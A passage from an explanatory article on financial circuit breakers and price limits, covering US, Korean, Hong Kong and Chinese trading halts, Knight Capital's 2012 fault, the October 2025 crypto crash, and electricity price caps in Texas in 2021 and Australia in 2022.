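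The auction also gives the automated systems a current reference price. A five-minute average from before the halt would place the new band around prices that no longer apply. If a technical fault prevents the auction, under the plan the processor waits until at least ten minutes after the pause began. It then uses the limit that the share had hit, 38 dollars in this example, as the reference and triples the width of the band for 30 seconds. Trading could then restart anywhere between 32.30 and 43.70 dollars.

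Reopening auctions make a trading halt last longer than the 15 minutes set by the rule. In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the official end of the market-wide halt, but the slowest securities took up to 30 minutes. An investor in one of those could have waited about 45 minutes in total.

### Korea's sidecar and Hong Kong's band

South Korea has a milder tool than a full halt, called a sidecar, which briefly suspends computer-generated program orders while other orders continue. On the Korea Exchange's main market, the long-standing trigger is a move of at least 5% in the main index futures that lasts for one minute. The exchange then suspends program sell orders for five minutes if the futures have fallen, or program buy orders if they have risen. It can do so only once a day.

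Program orders here mean trades that exploit price gaps between futures and stocks, and orders for a basket of 15 or more stocks at once. The sidecar therefore interrupts the process by which falling futures pulled down American stocks in May 2010. People can still sell, and so can programs that trade one stock at a time, because the rule restricts orders by type, regardless of whether a computer sent them.

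The Hong Kong exchange lets everybody keep trading within price limits. It compares the price of each incoming order with the share's price five minutes earlier and, for the largest companies, allows a difference of up to 10%. If a share traded at 100 Hong Kong dollars five minutes ago and an order would trade at 89, the exchange rejects the order and starts a five-minute cooling-off period, in which the share may trade only between 90 and 110. The exchange then lifts the limits. It needs no reopening auction because trading never stopped and there is a recent price.

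| Rule | What sets it off | What it stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide breaker | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% since the last close | All shares and their options | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% |
| US price band | 15 seconds in a limit state | One share | At least 5 minutes |
| Korean sidecar | Index futures up or down 5% for one minute | Program orders in the direction of the move | 5 minutes |
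| Hong Kong band | An order more than 10% from the price five minutes earlier | Trades outside the band in one share | 5 minutes |

A seller with bad news about the company would probably find Hong Kong's rule the most frustrating of the four. If the share is now worth 80, buyers won't pay 90, so there may be no trades for five minutes even though the market is open.

### Limits inside the firm

Exchanges can see prices and orders, but they usually can't tell whether a firm intended the orders it sent. A faulty program can buy thousands of different stocks without moving the price of any one far enough to trigger a halt. The firm running the program therefore needs its own limits.

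In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must check it and reject it if it would break a preset credit or capital limit, exceeds set limits on price or size, or looks like a duplicate. Each broker chooses its own limits but must keep direct control of these settings, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

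On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, showed what happens when numerical limits exist but the software does not apply them. The SEC described the fault in an October 2013 order. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still present on the missed server. That function was supposed to send small orders until it had filled the customer's order. But years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares without testing whether the function would still stop.

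When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million.

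Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's tool for monitoring positions relied on a person looking at a screen.

Unsure of the cause, staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old function there too. A kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones, would have stopped the losses from growing even before anyone found the fault.

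The exchange rules of the time offered little protection. The 10% halts for single shares did not apply in the first 15 minutes of trading, and according to the SEC's order, only 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Knight survived for a few days on its own before raising $400 million from investors, and it merged with a competitor the next year. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule.

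The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, require investment firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange immediately. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages their systems send. Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. A limit on repeated executions must disable a strategy after a set number of trades until a designated staff member turns it back on.

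That last requirement closely matches Knight's fault. If its software had stopped after 100 trades for each customer order (an invented figure), 212 orders could have produced at most 21,200 trades instead of 4 million. A kill switch would also have helped, but someone has to be willing to use it. It cancels good orders along with bad ones, including orders that protect the firm against losses elsewhere, and it does not undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then.

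### Price bands for the night

American exchanges did not trade overnight until late 2026, although some brokers and private trading venues did. The first exchanges began on the evening of Sunday 6 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026). They now close for only an hour, from 8 to 9 pm, on most working days. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8% of all share trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021. With so few orders, one mistaken trade can move a price a long way.

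The SEC had approved special price bands for these hours in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) on 5 August. They apply from 9 pm to 4 am, New York time, on nights beginning Sunday through Thursday. The exchange that lists a share calculates its band once each evening from the official closing price and the price of the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 pm. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher.

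Suppose a share closes at 50 dollars, the company then reports poor results, and by 7:45 pm the price is 42. The band runs from 33.60 to 60. If it were based on the closing price alone, it would run from 40 to 60, and the price could fall only 2 more dollars before reaching the limit.

A minimum width makes the bands much looser for cheap shares. If a share closes at 1 dollar or more, each limit must be at least 3 dollars from its reference price, which is more than 20% for any share below 15 dollars. A share that both closed and last traded at 5 dollars can trade anywhere between 2 and 8 dollars. At 2 dollars, the upper limit is 5 dollars and there is effectively no lower limit. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, but small orders can move the prices of cheap shares most easily.

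When a share reaches its price limit overnight, trading venues block trades outside the band but don't pause trading automatically, because the exchanges expect too few orders for a proper auction to restart it. If orders keep arriving outside the band, the listing exchange may halt the share until the overnight session ends. The London Metal Exchange used similar discretion when it suspended nickel trading in 2022, but the overnight rule fixes in advance the earliest time trading can resume.

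The overnight band is a strict hard cap because it does not move until 4 am. If news at midnight makes a 50-dollar share worth 30 dollars, nobody can trade it at 30 until then. The exchanges accepted this drawback and chose 4 am partly because companies often publish results early in the morning. Neither the overnight nor the daytime bands apply between 4 am and the 9:30 opening, so prices can move freely, though often still with few orders to steady them.

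Futures have tighter limits. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, S&P 500 futures may move no more than 7% overnight, and a move of 3.5% within an hour pauses them for two minutes. If prices fell sharply overnight, the futures could be stuck at their limit while the shares continued to fall. An automated trader that uses futures to offset the risk of its shares would then lose that protection. Its safest response might be to stop buying shares, which would leave even fewer buyers.

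The exchanges estimated that the bands would affect an average of only about one security a night: no S&P 500 shares, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other shares. The data came from Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue that already rejects orders more than 20% from the last daytime price, so the most extreme orders never appeared as trades. The exchanges tried to correct for this by counting trades more than 18% away. But trades made under a limit are a poor guide to how often traders would exceed it, and none of the data came from a night when the exchanges were open.

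For that reason the exchanges call the current bands Phase 1. They will report on the bands every quarter and plan to propose Phase 2 in time to introduce it by the last quarter of 2027. They expect the later bands to be narrower for some shares and to slide during the night when a price stays at its limit. Sliding bands would let the 50-dollar share fall to 30 dollars in steps before morning, but they would also let a run of mistaken orders move a price further than the current bands allow.

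## Do trading halts calm markets?

Exchanges have had rules for market-wide halts since 1988, but economists still disagree about whether a halt calms a falling market or speeds up the fall.

Supporters of trading halts argue that they give buyers time. When prices drop quickly, a pension fund that wants to buy cheap shares can't tell whether they are cheap because sellers know something or because nobody happens to be buying. During a halt, its managers can read the news, find the cash and place an order. Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that halts can help in this way when traders lack information. The presidential task force that studied the 1987 crash argued that a market without buyers will stop anyway, through chaos and failing systems, so exchanges should plan the stop in advance.

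The case against halts is that traders anticipate them. Suppose a fund must raise cash by the end of the day. Selling at once in a nervous market would cost it 1% of the value of its shares, and being locked out until tomorrow would cost it 5%. The fund should sell at once if it thinks the chance of a closure is above one in five. Its sale lowers the price, which makes a closure more likely and gives the next fund a reason to sell. Prices therefore move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

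The length of the halt matters a great deal. If trading will stop for only 15 minutes and the delay would cost the fund 0.5%, the fund gains nothing by rushing to trade beforehand, even if the halt is certain.

### What happens near the threshold

A magnet effect can arise without panic. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives one from a model of investors who plan ahead. A 2017 draft with the same title, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, explains the mechanism using two groups of investors who have the same information but disagree about how fast company profits will grow.

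The optimists borrow to hold more shares. While the market is open, they can keep their debts under control by selling some shares whenever prices fall. Once it closes for the day, they can't sell, and a further drop might leave them unable to repay. They therefore stop borrowing altogether when the price reaches the threshold for a halt, and the price has to fall to what the pessimists think the shares are worth.

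Suppose optimists value a share at 100 dollars and pessimists value it at 80. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two values, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth, that price is about 98 dollars, but with a circuit breaker it is 80 at the threshold that halts trading. If they own half, the circuit breaker lowers the price from about 90 dollars to 80. The distortion is largest when pessimists hold little of the wealth, which surprised Chen and his co-authors.

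The optimists know all this, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. In the published version, volatility and trading jump as the threshold approaches, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The extra volatility makes a halt more likely. In the draft, this increase in the likelihood of a halt is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. It disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly have crossed the threshold anyway.

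An exchange that sets its circuit breaker's trigger by counting how often prices fell 5% in years without one will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will stop trading. The draft also shows why people can disagree about whether a halt calmed a market. The breaker makes very large daily price swings rarer because it stops trading, but it makes medium-sized swings more common and raises volatility while trading is open.

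A halt can leave investors better or worse off, depending on why they trade. Some trade to share risk, such as a retired couple selling shares to someone who can better afford a loss. A halt prevents these trades, which would have helped both sides. Others trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, so stopping them can leave them better off. The 2017 draft counted only the first kind of trade and found only losses from halts. The 2024 version includes both kinds, and Chen and colleagues conclude that halts can raise or lower welfare.

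In the draft's model, the market stays shut for the rest of the day once it hits the threshold. That accurately describes the American halt at a 20% drop, which has never been triggered, but not the 15-minute halts at 7% and 13%.

### March 2020

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reviews the exchanges' four trading halts of March 2020 and concludes that they appeared to have calmed volatility without causing harm. The exchanges conducted the review with advisers from six investment and trading firms. The table shows how the S&P 500 moved from the previous close on each day.

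| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts did not stop the decline. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, and on three of them it closed below the 7% trigger. The exchanges' claim is about volatility, which they measured by how far quoted prices moved from one second to the next. Volatility was unusually high on these days and subsided soon after the reopening auctions.

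It is less clear how far volatility fell. According to the body of the report, ordinary shares were later about as volatile as on other turbulent days that spring, and only exchange-traded funds were near the calm level of January. The conclusions mention only the January level, which makes the halts look more successful.

Timing is a bigger problem, because three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening bell, when prices normally swing before settling. Volatility would probably have dropped without a halt too. The 18 March halt is a better test because it came in the middle of the day, after two hours of decline. The index then lost almost another 3 percentage points before recovering to finish 5.2% down, which could be used to argue either for or against halts.

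The evidence that the halts did little harm is stronger. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as an ordinary January opening, so buyers had not left the market. After those halts, more stocks hit the top of their price bands than the bottom, as one would expect if the auctions had restarted trading at prices that were too low.

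The MWCB Working Group also looked for a magnet effect and found none. Its main argument was that the index did not seem drawn to the triggers. On 11 March it fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% and turned back before reaching 13%. But a magnet effect would only make a halt more likely, so two near misses can't rule it out. On the three days with early halts, there was also hardly any trading before the halt to study, because futures had already hit their limit overnight and sellers were waiting for the market to open.

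A less prominent but more persuasive finding is that, in the last few minutes before the halt on 18 March, traders were willing to buy or sell close to January quantities of most kinds of security at the best prices. Those quantities would probably have been much smaller in a stampede.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade group, studied the same four halts and reached a similar view. It reported that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed, and that traders held back from aggressive orders just before each halt. Its press release gives no figures, and its members run the circuit breakers. The researchers compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference. Both groups stopped trading at the same moment, so the comparison shows that index membership mattered little, but not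 what would have happened without a halt. Less favourably for supporters of halts, the study also found that firms that supply bids and offers were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds more mixed effects. It estimates the effect of halts by comparing changes around them with changes in a comparison group. Immediately after reopening, volatility rose and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, which fits the theory that halts bring in buyers.

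### Thousands of small halts

Market-wide halts are so rare that four is a large sample, but halts in single shares are far more common. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large European trading venues. As a share neared its threshold, traders placed less aggressive orders, traded less often and moved prices less, whereas the magnet theory predicts that trading would speed up. When a share was falling, its price tended to recover slightly just before the interruption.

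The venues published some of the thresholds in the sample and kept others secret. Traders can't rush to trade ahead of a threshold they don't know about, so a magnet effect should appear only where the threshold is public. Clapham found the same slowdown with public and secret thresholds, and at both higher and lower levels of high-frequency trading.

The result may not extend to a market-wide crash. When one company's shares fall for no clear reason, investors with money in the rest of the market can buy the shares, and the halt lasts minutes. In a crash, many of those investors need cash themselves.

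### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a volatile year for its stock market. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit both triggers. Its loss grew from 5% to 7% in the seven minutes after the first halt. On 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed about half an hour after opening. The first halt took up 15 of those minutes, so investors had about 15 minutes to trade. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

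Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. They linked the magnet effect near the triggers to unequal information and a lack of traders willing to take the other side. Individual investors, who dominate the Chinese market, had never traded under such a rule and had no way to know how others would react.

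Later in 2016, an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited the episode when it recommended raising the American trigger from 7% back to 10%. The MWCB Working Group rejected that advice after March 2020, and the only person who sat on both bodies agreed with the rejection.

### Why the findings differ

China's trading-halt rule resembles the first American rule more than the current one. On 27 October 1997, both American triggers stopped trading. Some in the industry believed this might have added to the selling, because the triggers were so close together and the second closed the market early.

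| Market | First halt | Next trigger | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 30 minutes, at 4.5% | 7%, market closed for the day | Reached in 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 15 minutes, at 5% | 7%, market closed for the day | Reached in 7 minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 15 minutes, at 7% | 13%, another 15 minutes | Not reached on any of the four days |

In both cases that went badly, the index was less than 3 percentage points from a closure when trading resumed, and anyone who didn't sell at once risked having to wait until the next day. In March 2020, the index was 6 points from the next trigger, which would have halted trading for only another 15 minutes. Both the arithmetic of the fund that needs cash and the model by Chen and colleagues predict a magnet effect in the first two cases and none in the third.

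The design of the halt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. China's market had many inexperienced investors, while professional firms do much of the trading in American and European shares. Researchers also define "magnet effect" differently. Clapham measured how traders behave just before a threshold, while the American exchanges looked mainly at where the index stopped falling. In the model, the effect is how much a circuit breaker raises the probability of reaching the threshold, which nobody can observe directly.

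Researchers can also easily find a magnet effect where none exists. Suppose an index is down 6% and a coin toss decides whether it next moves up or down 1 percentage point. A researcher who looks only at days when trading halted at a 7% drop will find that the last move was always downward. Careful researchers try to correct for this, but they need many similar days without a halt.

### Korea's year of sidecars

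South Korea's sidecar, which suspends program orders for five minutes, has recently produced by far the largest record for a rule of its kind. The exchange used it three times on the main market, the Kospi, in all of 2025. 박 (2026) reported in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* that the exchange had used it 42 times there and 26 times on the smaller Kosdaq in 2026 by 28 July. Two days later, Lee (2026) gave totals of 43 and 29 in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*. One of the Kosdaq figures must be slightly wrong, because they differ by three over two days and the exchange can use the sidecar only once a day in each market.

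By 23 September the totals were 49 and 32, compared with 26 and 19 during the 2008 financial crisis (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). There had been no sidecars since the beginning of that month, but the Kospi count reached 62 on 25 November, more than the 60 in the previous 24 years combined (이데일리, 2026, *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다*). There is at most one a day, so the Kospi had a sidecar on more than a quarter of the year's trading days.

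On 4 December the Kospi opened almost 2% higher, then fell so sharply that the exchange suspended program sell orders on both the Kospi and the Kosdaq, according to 이데일리's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026). That brings the year's total number of suspensions to at least 63 on the Kospi and, counting two in October, at least 35 on the Kosdaq.

Full halts followed several of these sidecars. On 23 June, all Kospi trading stopped for 20 minutes after the index had stayed at least 8% down for one minute, according to 황's *8%대 급락에 코스피 서킷브레이커…사이드카도 잇단 발동* (2026). On 28 and 29 July, a full halt again followed a sidecar in early trading, and the same happened on the Kosdaq on 15 October. The next day, the Kosdaq rebounded by more than 5% and the exchange suspended program buy orders, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

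A market that falls 8% must first fall 5%, so a sidecar will come before nearly every full halt, whether it helps or not. The days critics cite therefore don't prove that the sidecar doesn't work. A fairer test would count how often prices recovered after a sell-side sidecar and compare that with similar falls without one. Nobody seems to have published such a count, and the headline totals mix suspensions of selling with suspensions of buying.

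The critics quoted by Lee also object that orders may pile up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards, and that investors may hurry to trade as the threshold approaches, which is the magnet effect again. The magnet effect is less plausible for individual investors, because the sidecar never stops their orders. It could apply to firms with a large program order to finish, although five minutes is a short wait. Im adds that one large program trade, or a brief gap between the prices of futures and shares, can set off the sidecar just as a real threat to the market can.

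The sidecar also does little about selling that starts outside the futures market. On 23 November the selling followed losses in New York and worries about the artificial intelligence industry, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors who want to sell chipmakers for such reasons don't need a fall in futures prices to prompt them, and they could keep selling throughout the suspension.

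The Korea Exchange has defended the sidecar as a barrier against shocks from the futures market. It told 박 that it would improve the system if necessary but resisted calls to abolish it. The current thresholds date from 2001, and the Kospi threshold had not changed as of 23 November. No official evaluation of the 2026 suspensions appears to be public.

Reformers often mention that the United States abandoned its own sidecar. The New York Stock Exchange introduced one in 1988 and scrapped it in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading turns information into prices. However, a 12-point fall in S&P 500 futures triggered the American sidecar. That was a fall of more than 4% in late 1988 but only about 1% by early 1999, because the index had more than quadrupled, so the rule had come to interrupt fairly ordinary days.

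Korea's trigger is a percentage, so a rising index does not erode it in the same way. The Korean sidecar became routine because the market became far more volatile. The effect on traders may still be similar, because a firm that expects a suspension every fourth day has good reason to plan around it. For example, it could split a basket of 15 shares, which counts as a program order, into two smaller baskets.

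### A market that nobody could stop

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many separate platforms, with no trading halt that covers them all. On 10 October 2025, shortly before 5 pm in New York, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 earlier that day, fell to about $105,000. A fall of that size in the S&P 500 would have passed the 7% and 13% triggers.

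Much of the selling was automatic. Crypto platforms let customers make large bets with a small deposit, and their software closes a bet when the deposit no longer covers the likely loss. A customer who puts down $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price drops 10%. The software sells the bitcoin before then, and the sale pushes the price closer to the point where the software must close the next customer's bet. CoinGlass, which tracks these markets, counted more than $19 billion of forcibly closed bets within 24 hours, held by about 1.6 million traders.

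Some platforms ran short of money to cover losses that exceeded customers' deposits. Their software then closed other traders' profitable bets on the opposite side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. A trader who had bet against one currency to protect a holding in another could lose that protection during the crash.

USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest platform, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers had used it as a deposit, and Binance's software valued it at the price on Binance. The company later paid about 283 million dollars to customers hurt by this and similar errors. A price band for single assets, like the one for American shares, might well have prevented much of that damage, because the price was wrong on one platform and there were buyers on others.

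It is harder to say whether a market-wide halt would have helped. If one platform had paused alone, its customers would have sold on the others. A pause everywhere would have given people time to add to their deposits, but their bets would have stayed open. If trading had resumed at a much lower price, the software would have had to close even more of them at once.

Unlike bitcoin traders, American shareholders had a weekend to think before their market reopened. The stock market had closed less than an hour before the announcement, after losing 2.7% over an earlier tariff threat. By Monday Trump had softened his tone, and the S&P 500 rose 1.6%. But shareholders also had far less borrowed money at stake, so they would probably have lost much less than bitcoin traders even if the stock market had been open that evening.

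### Halts happen only on extreme days

Most of the evidence shares a problem. Exchanges halt trading on the worst days, so researchers can't fairly compare those days with ordinary ones. Extreme volatility also tends to fade by itself, so a study that measures a market when it is most volatile and again half an hour later will usually find it calmer, with or without a halt.

Comparing bad days with other bad days is fairer, but there are few of them. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021. Four of those were the days in March 2020 when trading halted. The other twelve happened under different rules, and many of them before computers did most of the trading. Governments also intervene in a crisis. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero the day before the third halt and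 announced emergency lending the day before the fourth, so nobody can separate the effect of a 15-minute pause from the effect of the central bank's actions.

Korea's many sidecars could allow a better comparison. Researchers could compare days when futures fell 5.1% and triggered a sidecar with days when they fell 4.9% and did not. The two groups should otherwise be similar. The method would still miss part of any magnet effect, because traders would rush to trade as futures neared the threshold on both kinds of day.

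*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) compares short and long auctions that the exchange held after suspending trading in individual shares in July and August 2011. The length of these auctions varies for reasons unrelated to how badly the share is doing, so the comparison isolates the effect of extra waiting time on later trading and volatility. This method can help an exchange decide how long a pause should last, but not whether to pause at all, because trading had already stopped in every share that went to auction.

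## What happens when the price cap sits inside a power grid?

A grid operator can't pause its dispatch software the way an exchange pauses trading, so if the calculated price looks wrong, someone has to change the price or take over the software's decisions. Texas regulators raised the price in February 2021. In Australia in June 2022, an automatic cap lowered the price, and so many generators withdrew that the operator had to take over dispatch.

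### How dispatch software sets a price

Each generator offers the software an amount of power at a price. With three generators producing *a*, *b* and *c* megawatts, the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost might be

minimise 20*a* + 60*b* + 250*c*, subject to *a* + *b* + *c* = *D*, *a* ≤ 500, *b* ≤ 300, *c* ≤ 200

where *D* is demand and the first three numbers are the offers in dollars per megawatt hour. The market price is what it would cost to supply one more megawatt hour. If demand is 900 megawatts, the two cheaper generators run flat out and the third supplies the last 100, so the price is 250 dollars. Every generator receives that price, including the one that offered at 20.

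Suppose a cold front then lifts demand to 1,100 megawatts. The generators can produce only 1,000, and the operator holds back 250 of that as a reserve in case a generator fails, so it has to disconnect customers who are using 350 megawatts.

| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Power customers want | 900 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Demand in the software | 900 MW | 750 MW |
| Generator at 20 dollars | 500 MW | 500 MW |
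| Generator at 60 dollars | 300 MW | 250 MW |
| Generator at 250 dollars | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| Price | 250 dollars | 60 dollars |

The price has fallen by three-quarters during a blackout. The software solved its problem correctly, but *D* included only the customers who still had power.

One remedy is to treat disconnected demand as a very expensive fourth generator. If *u* megawatts are disconnected, the software adds *V* × *u* to the cost, where *V* is what a customer would pay to avoid losing power (engineers call this the value of lost load). It also requires *a* + *b* + *c* + *u* to equal the full 1,100 megawatts of demand. While *u* is above zero, one more megawatt of demand means one more megawatt disconnected, so the price is *V*.

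### Texas raises the price to $9,000

Texas pays generators only for the power they produce, not for standing ready, so it relies on high prices during shortages to bring plants into service. Its regulator, the Public Utility Commission, ordered a formula that raises the price as reserves shrink. In February 2021 the commission's rules set both the value of lost load and the maximum price at $9,000 per megawatt hour.

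Almost half of Texas's generating equipment froze and went offline when Winter Storm Uri hit over the Valentine's Day weekend. Early on Monday 15 February, ERCOT, the company that runs the grid, began compulsory blackouts, according to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). The court wrote that the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, was at or below 59.4 for just over four minutes, and that nine minutes at that level could have brought down the whole grid for weeks or months.

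With more than 10,000 megawatts of demand disconnected, the price at times fell to about $1,200. ERCOT believed the formula was treating the power it held in reserve as a sign that the blackouts were over. At an emergency meeting that evening, the commission reasoned that scarcity is at its maximum when customers lose power, so the price should be too. It ordered ERCOT to include the disconnected demand in its pricing. Staff did so by typing a value into the formula, which raised the price to $9,000. It stayed there for about three and a half days, until the morning of 19 February.

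In its first order, the commission also told ERCOT to raise prices for hours that had already passed. It dropped that instruction the next day, which made sense, because it was too late for a generator to start up or a factory to shut down in response to a higher price for Monday morning.

The orders also suspended a second price cap, which was meant to be lower and was set at the greater of $2,000 and 50 times the price of natural gas. Gas had become so expensive that the commission feared this cap might exceed $9,000, which would happen if gas rose above $180 per million British thermal units (BTU). At $180, a plant that burns 8 million BTU per megawatt hour would spend $1,440 per megawatt hour on fuel alone, so an electricity price of $1,200 could have kept some working plants offline.

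But $9,000 is far more than such a plant would need, and a higher price could not quickly thaw the frozen plants. The rest of the increase probably affected mainly large industrial users, who had a strong reason to cut consumption. The court declined to judge whether the price or the blackouts had saved the grid.

A utility that had to buy 100 megawatts at the market price paid $900,000 an hour. Some utilities went bankrupt, and all three commissioners resigned.

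### The last 32 hours

ERCOT cancelled its last blackout instruction at 11:55 pm on 17 February but left the price at $9,000. Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, told the commission on 4 March that this had kept the price too high for "an additional 32 hours" and added $16 billion in costs, according to Rappler's *Texas grid operator made price error during winter storm*.

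A week later, in a second letter, Potomac Economics (2021) explained that correcting the error would not save consumers $16 billion. Many suppliers owned power stations or had bought power in advance at a fixed price, so much of the money would only have moved within companies or between parties already protected by contracts. After cancelling out each company's offsetting positions, Potomac estimated that all its proposed corrections would change ERCOT's payments by $5.1 billion. About $900 million of that came from a separate mistake, ERCOT's pricing of reserves above $9,000, and the other $4.2 billion or so came from the extra hours.

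Roughly $1 billion of this paid generators for power they did not produce. In the three-generator example, suppose demand returns to 900 megawatts but the price stays at $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The most expensive generator would make a profit of $8,750 per megawatt-hour if it sold its remaining 100 megawatts, but the grid doesn't need that power. Under the Texas rules, the operator would owe the generator $875,000 an hour for the lost profit. Potomac Economics considered such charges especially harmful because even a company that had bought all its power in advance had to pay a share.

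ERCOT had notified the market that the emergency would last until the morning of 19 February. Bill Magness, then its chief executive, defended the decision to legislators. He said a lower price might have restarted the blackouts by letting generators leave and industrial demand return.

The wording of the orders supports the monitor's reading, since the orders referred to demand "that is being shed", and by 18 February ERCOT was no longer shedding any. Potomac Economics also pointed out that ERCOT had a surplus of generators offering power at well below $9,000. The surplus weakens ERCOT's argument but doesn't refute it, because the high price was keeping industrial demand down at the time. The monitor accepted that generators could have taken ERCOT's notice as an instruction to keep running, and was willing to have ERCOT reimburse any whose costs exceeded their revenue at the corrected price.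 Paying those generators directly would have kept them running without charging every buyer $9,000.

S&P Global reported that the commission refused to change the prices. By the time of the second letter, many futures contracts had settled at the uncorrected price, so a correction would have created new losses elsewhere.

### The courts and the current Texas rules

Luminant, which both sells and buys power, said the storm had cost it a net $1 billion and challenged the commission's orders. In 2023 the Texas Court of Appeals ruled for Luminant in *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas*. The court held that the commission had exceeded its authority, because state law says that competition should determine electricity prices.

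The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in June 2024. It said the law requires competitive methods only "to the greatest extent feasible" and also gives the commission "complete authority" over ERCOT to keep the grid reliable. The commission, not judges, was therefore responsible for deciding when to limit competition. The case was about the orders themselves, so it did not settle the argument over the last 32 hours.

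Luminant also objected that the commission had never filed the orders for publication in the state's official register. The Supreme Court of Texas found that posting them online was enough. The register publishes rules almost two weeks after the filing deadline, and these orders would have expired by then.

Texas has since replaced the improvised override with a standing one. A protocol that the commission approved in July 2021 requires ERCOT to set the price at the maximum whenever a shortage cuts off customers in an emergency. Because the blackout is the trigger, there is less room to dispute when the high price should end. The Texas Lawbook reported that the court upheld this protocol too. By then, the maximum had fallen to $5,000.

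A 2023 law also limits how the commission can direct ERCOT. The commission normally has to use a formal proceeding, a rule or a written order backed by a majority of commissioners. It may give a spoken instruction in an emergency, but it must first set criteria for what counts as an emergency.

### Australia's cap and the missing generators

Australia's National Electricity Market covers the country's eastern and southern states. In June 2022 its maximum price was A$15,100 per megawatt hour. A second cap of A$300 applied only after a long run of high prices. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, gives these levels in *June 2022 administered pricing event*.

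For each region, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) adds up the five-minute prices of the past seven days, 2,016 in all, and this running total triggers the lower cap. In June 2022 the cap took effect once the total passed 1,359,100 dollars, an average price of about 674 dollars. Seven and a half hours at the maximum price would almost be enough to reach that total. The trigger therefore measures the financial strain on buyers, not whether the grid is short of power.

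AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) describes coal shortages, cold weather and breakdowns that, with planned maintenance, left offline about a fifth of the capacity needed for a winter peak. Gas also cost 30 to 50 dollars a gigajoule by mid-May. At 40 dollars a gigajoule, an old gas plant that burns 11 gigajoules per megawatt hour would spend 440 dollars on fuel for each megawatt hour and lose 140 dollars by selling it at the 300 dollar cap.

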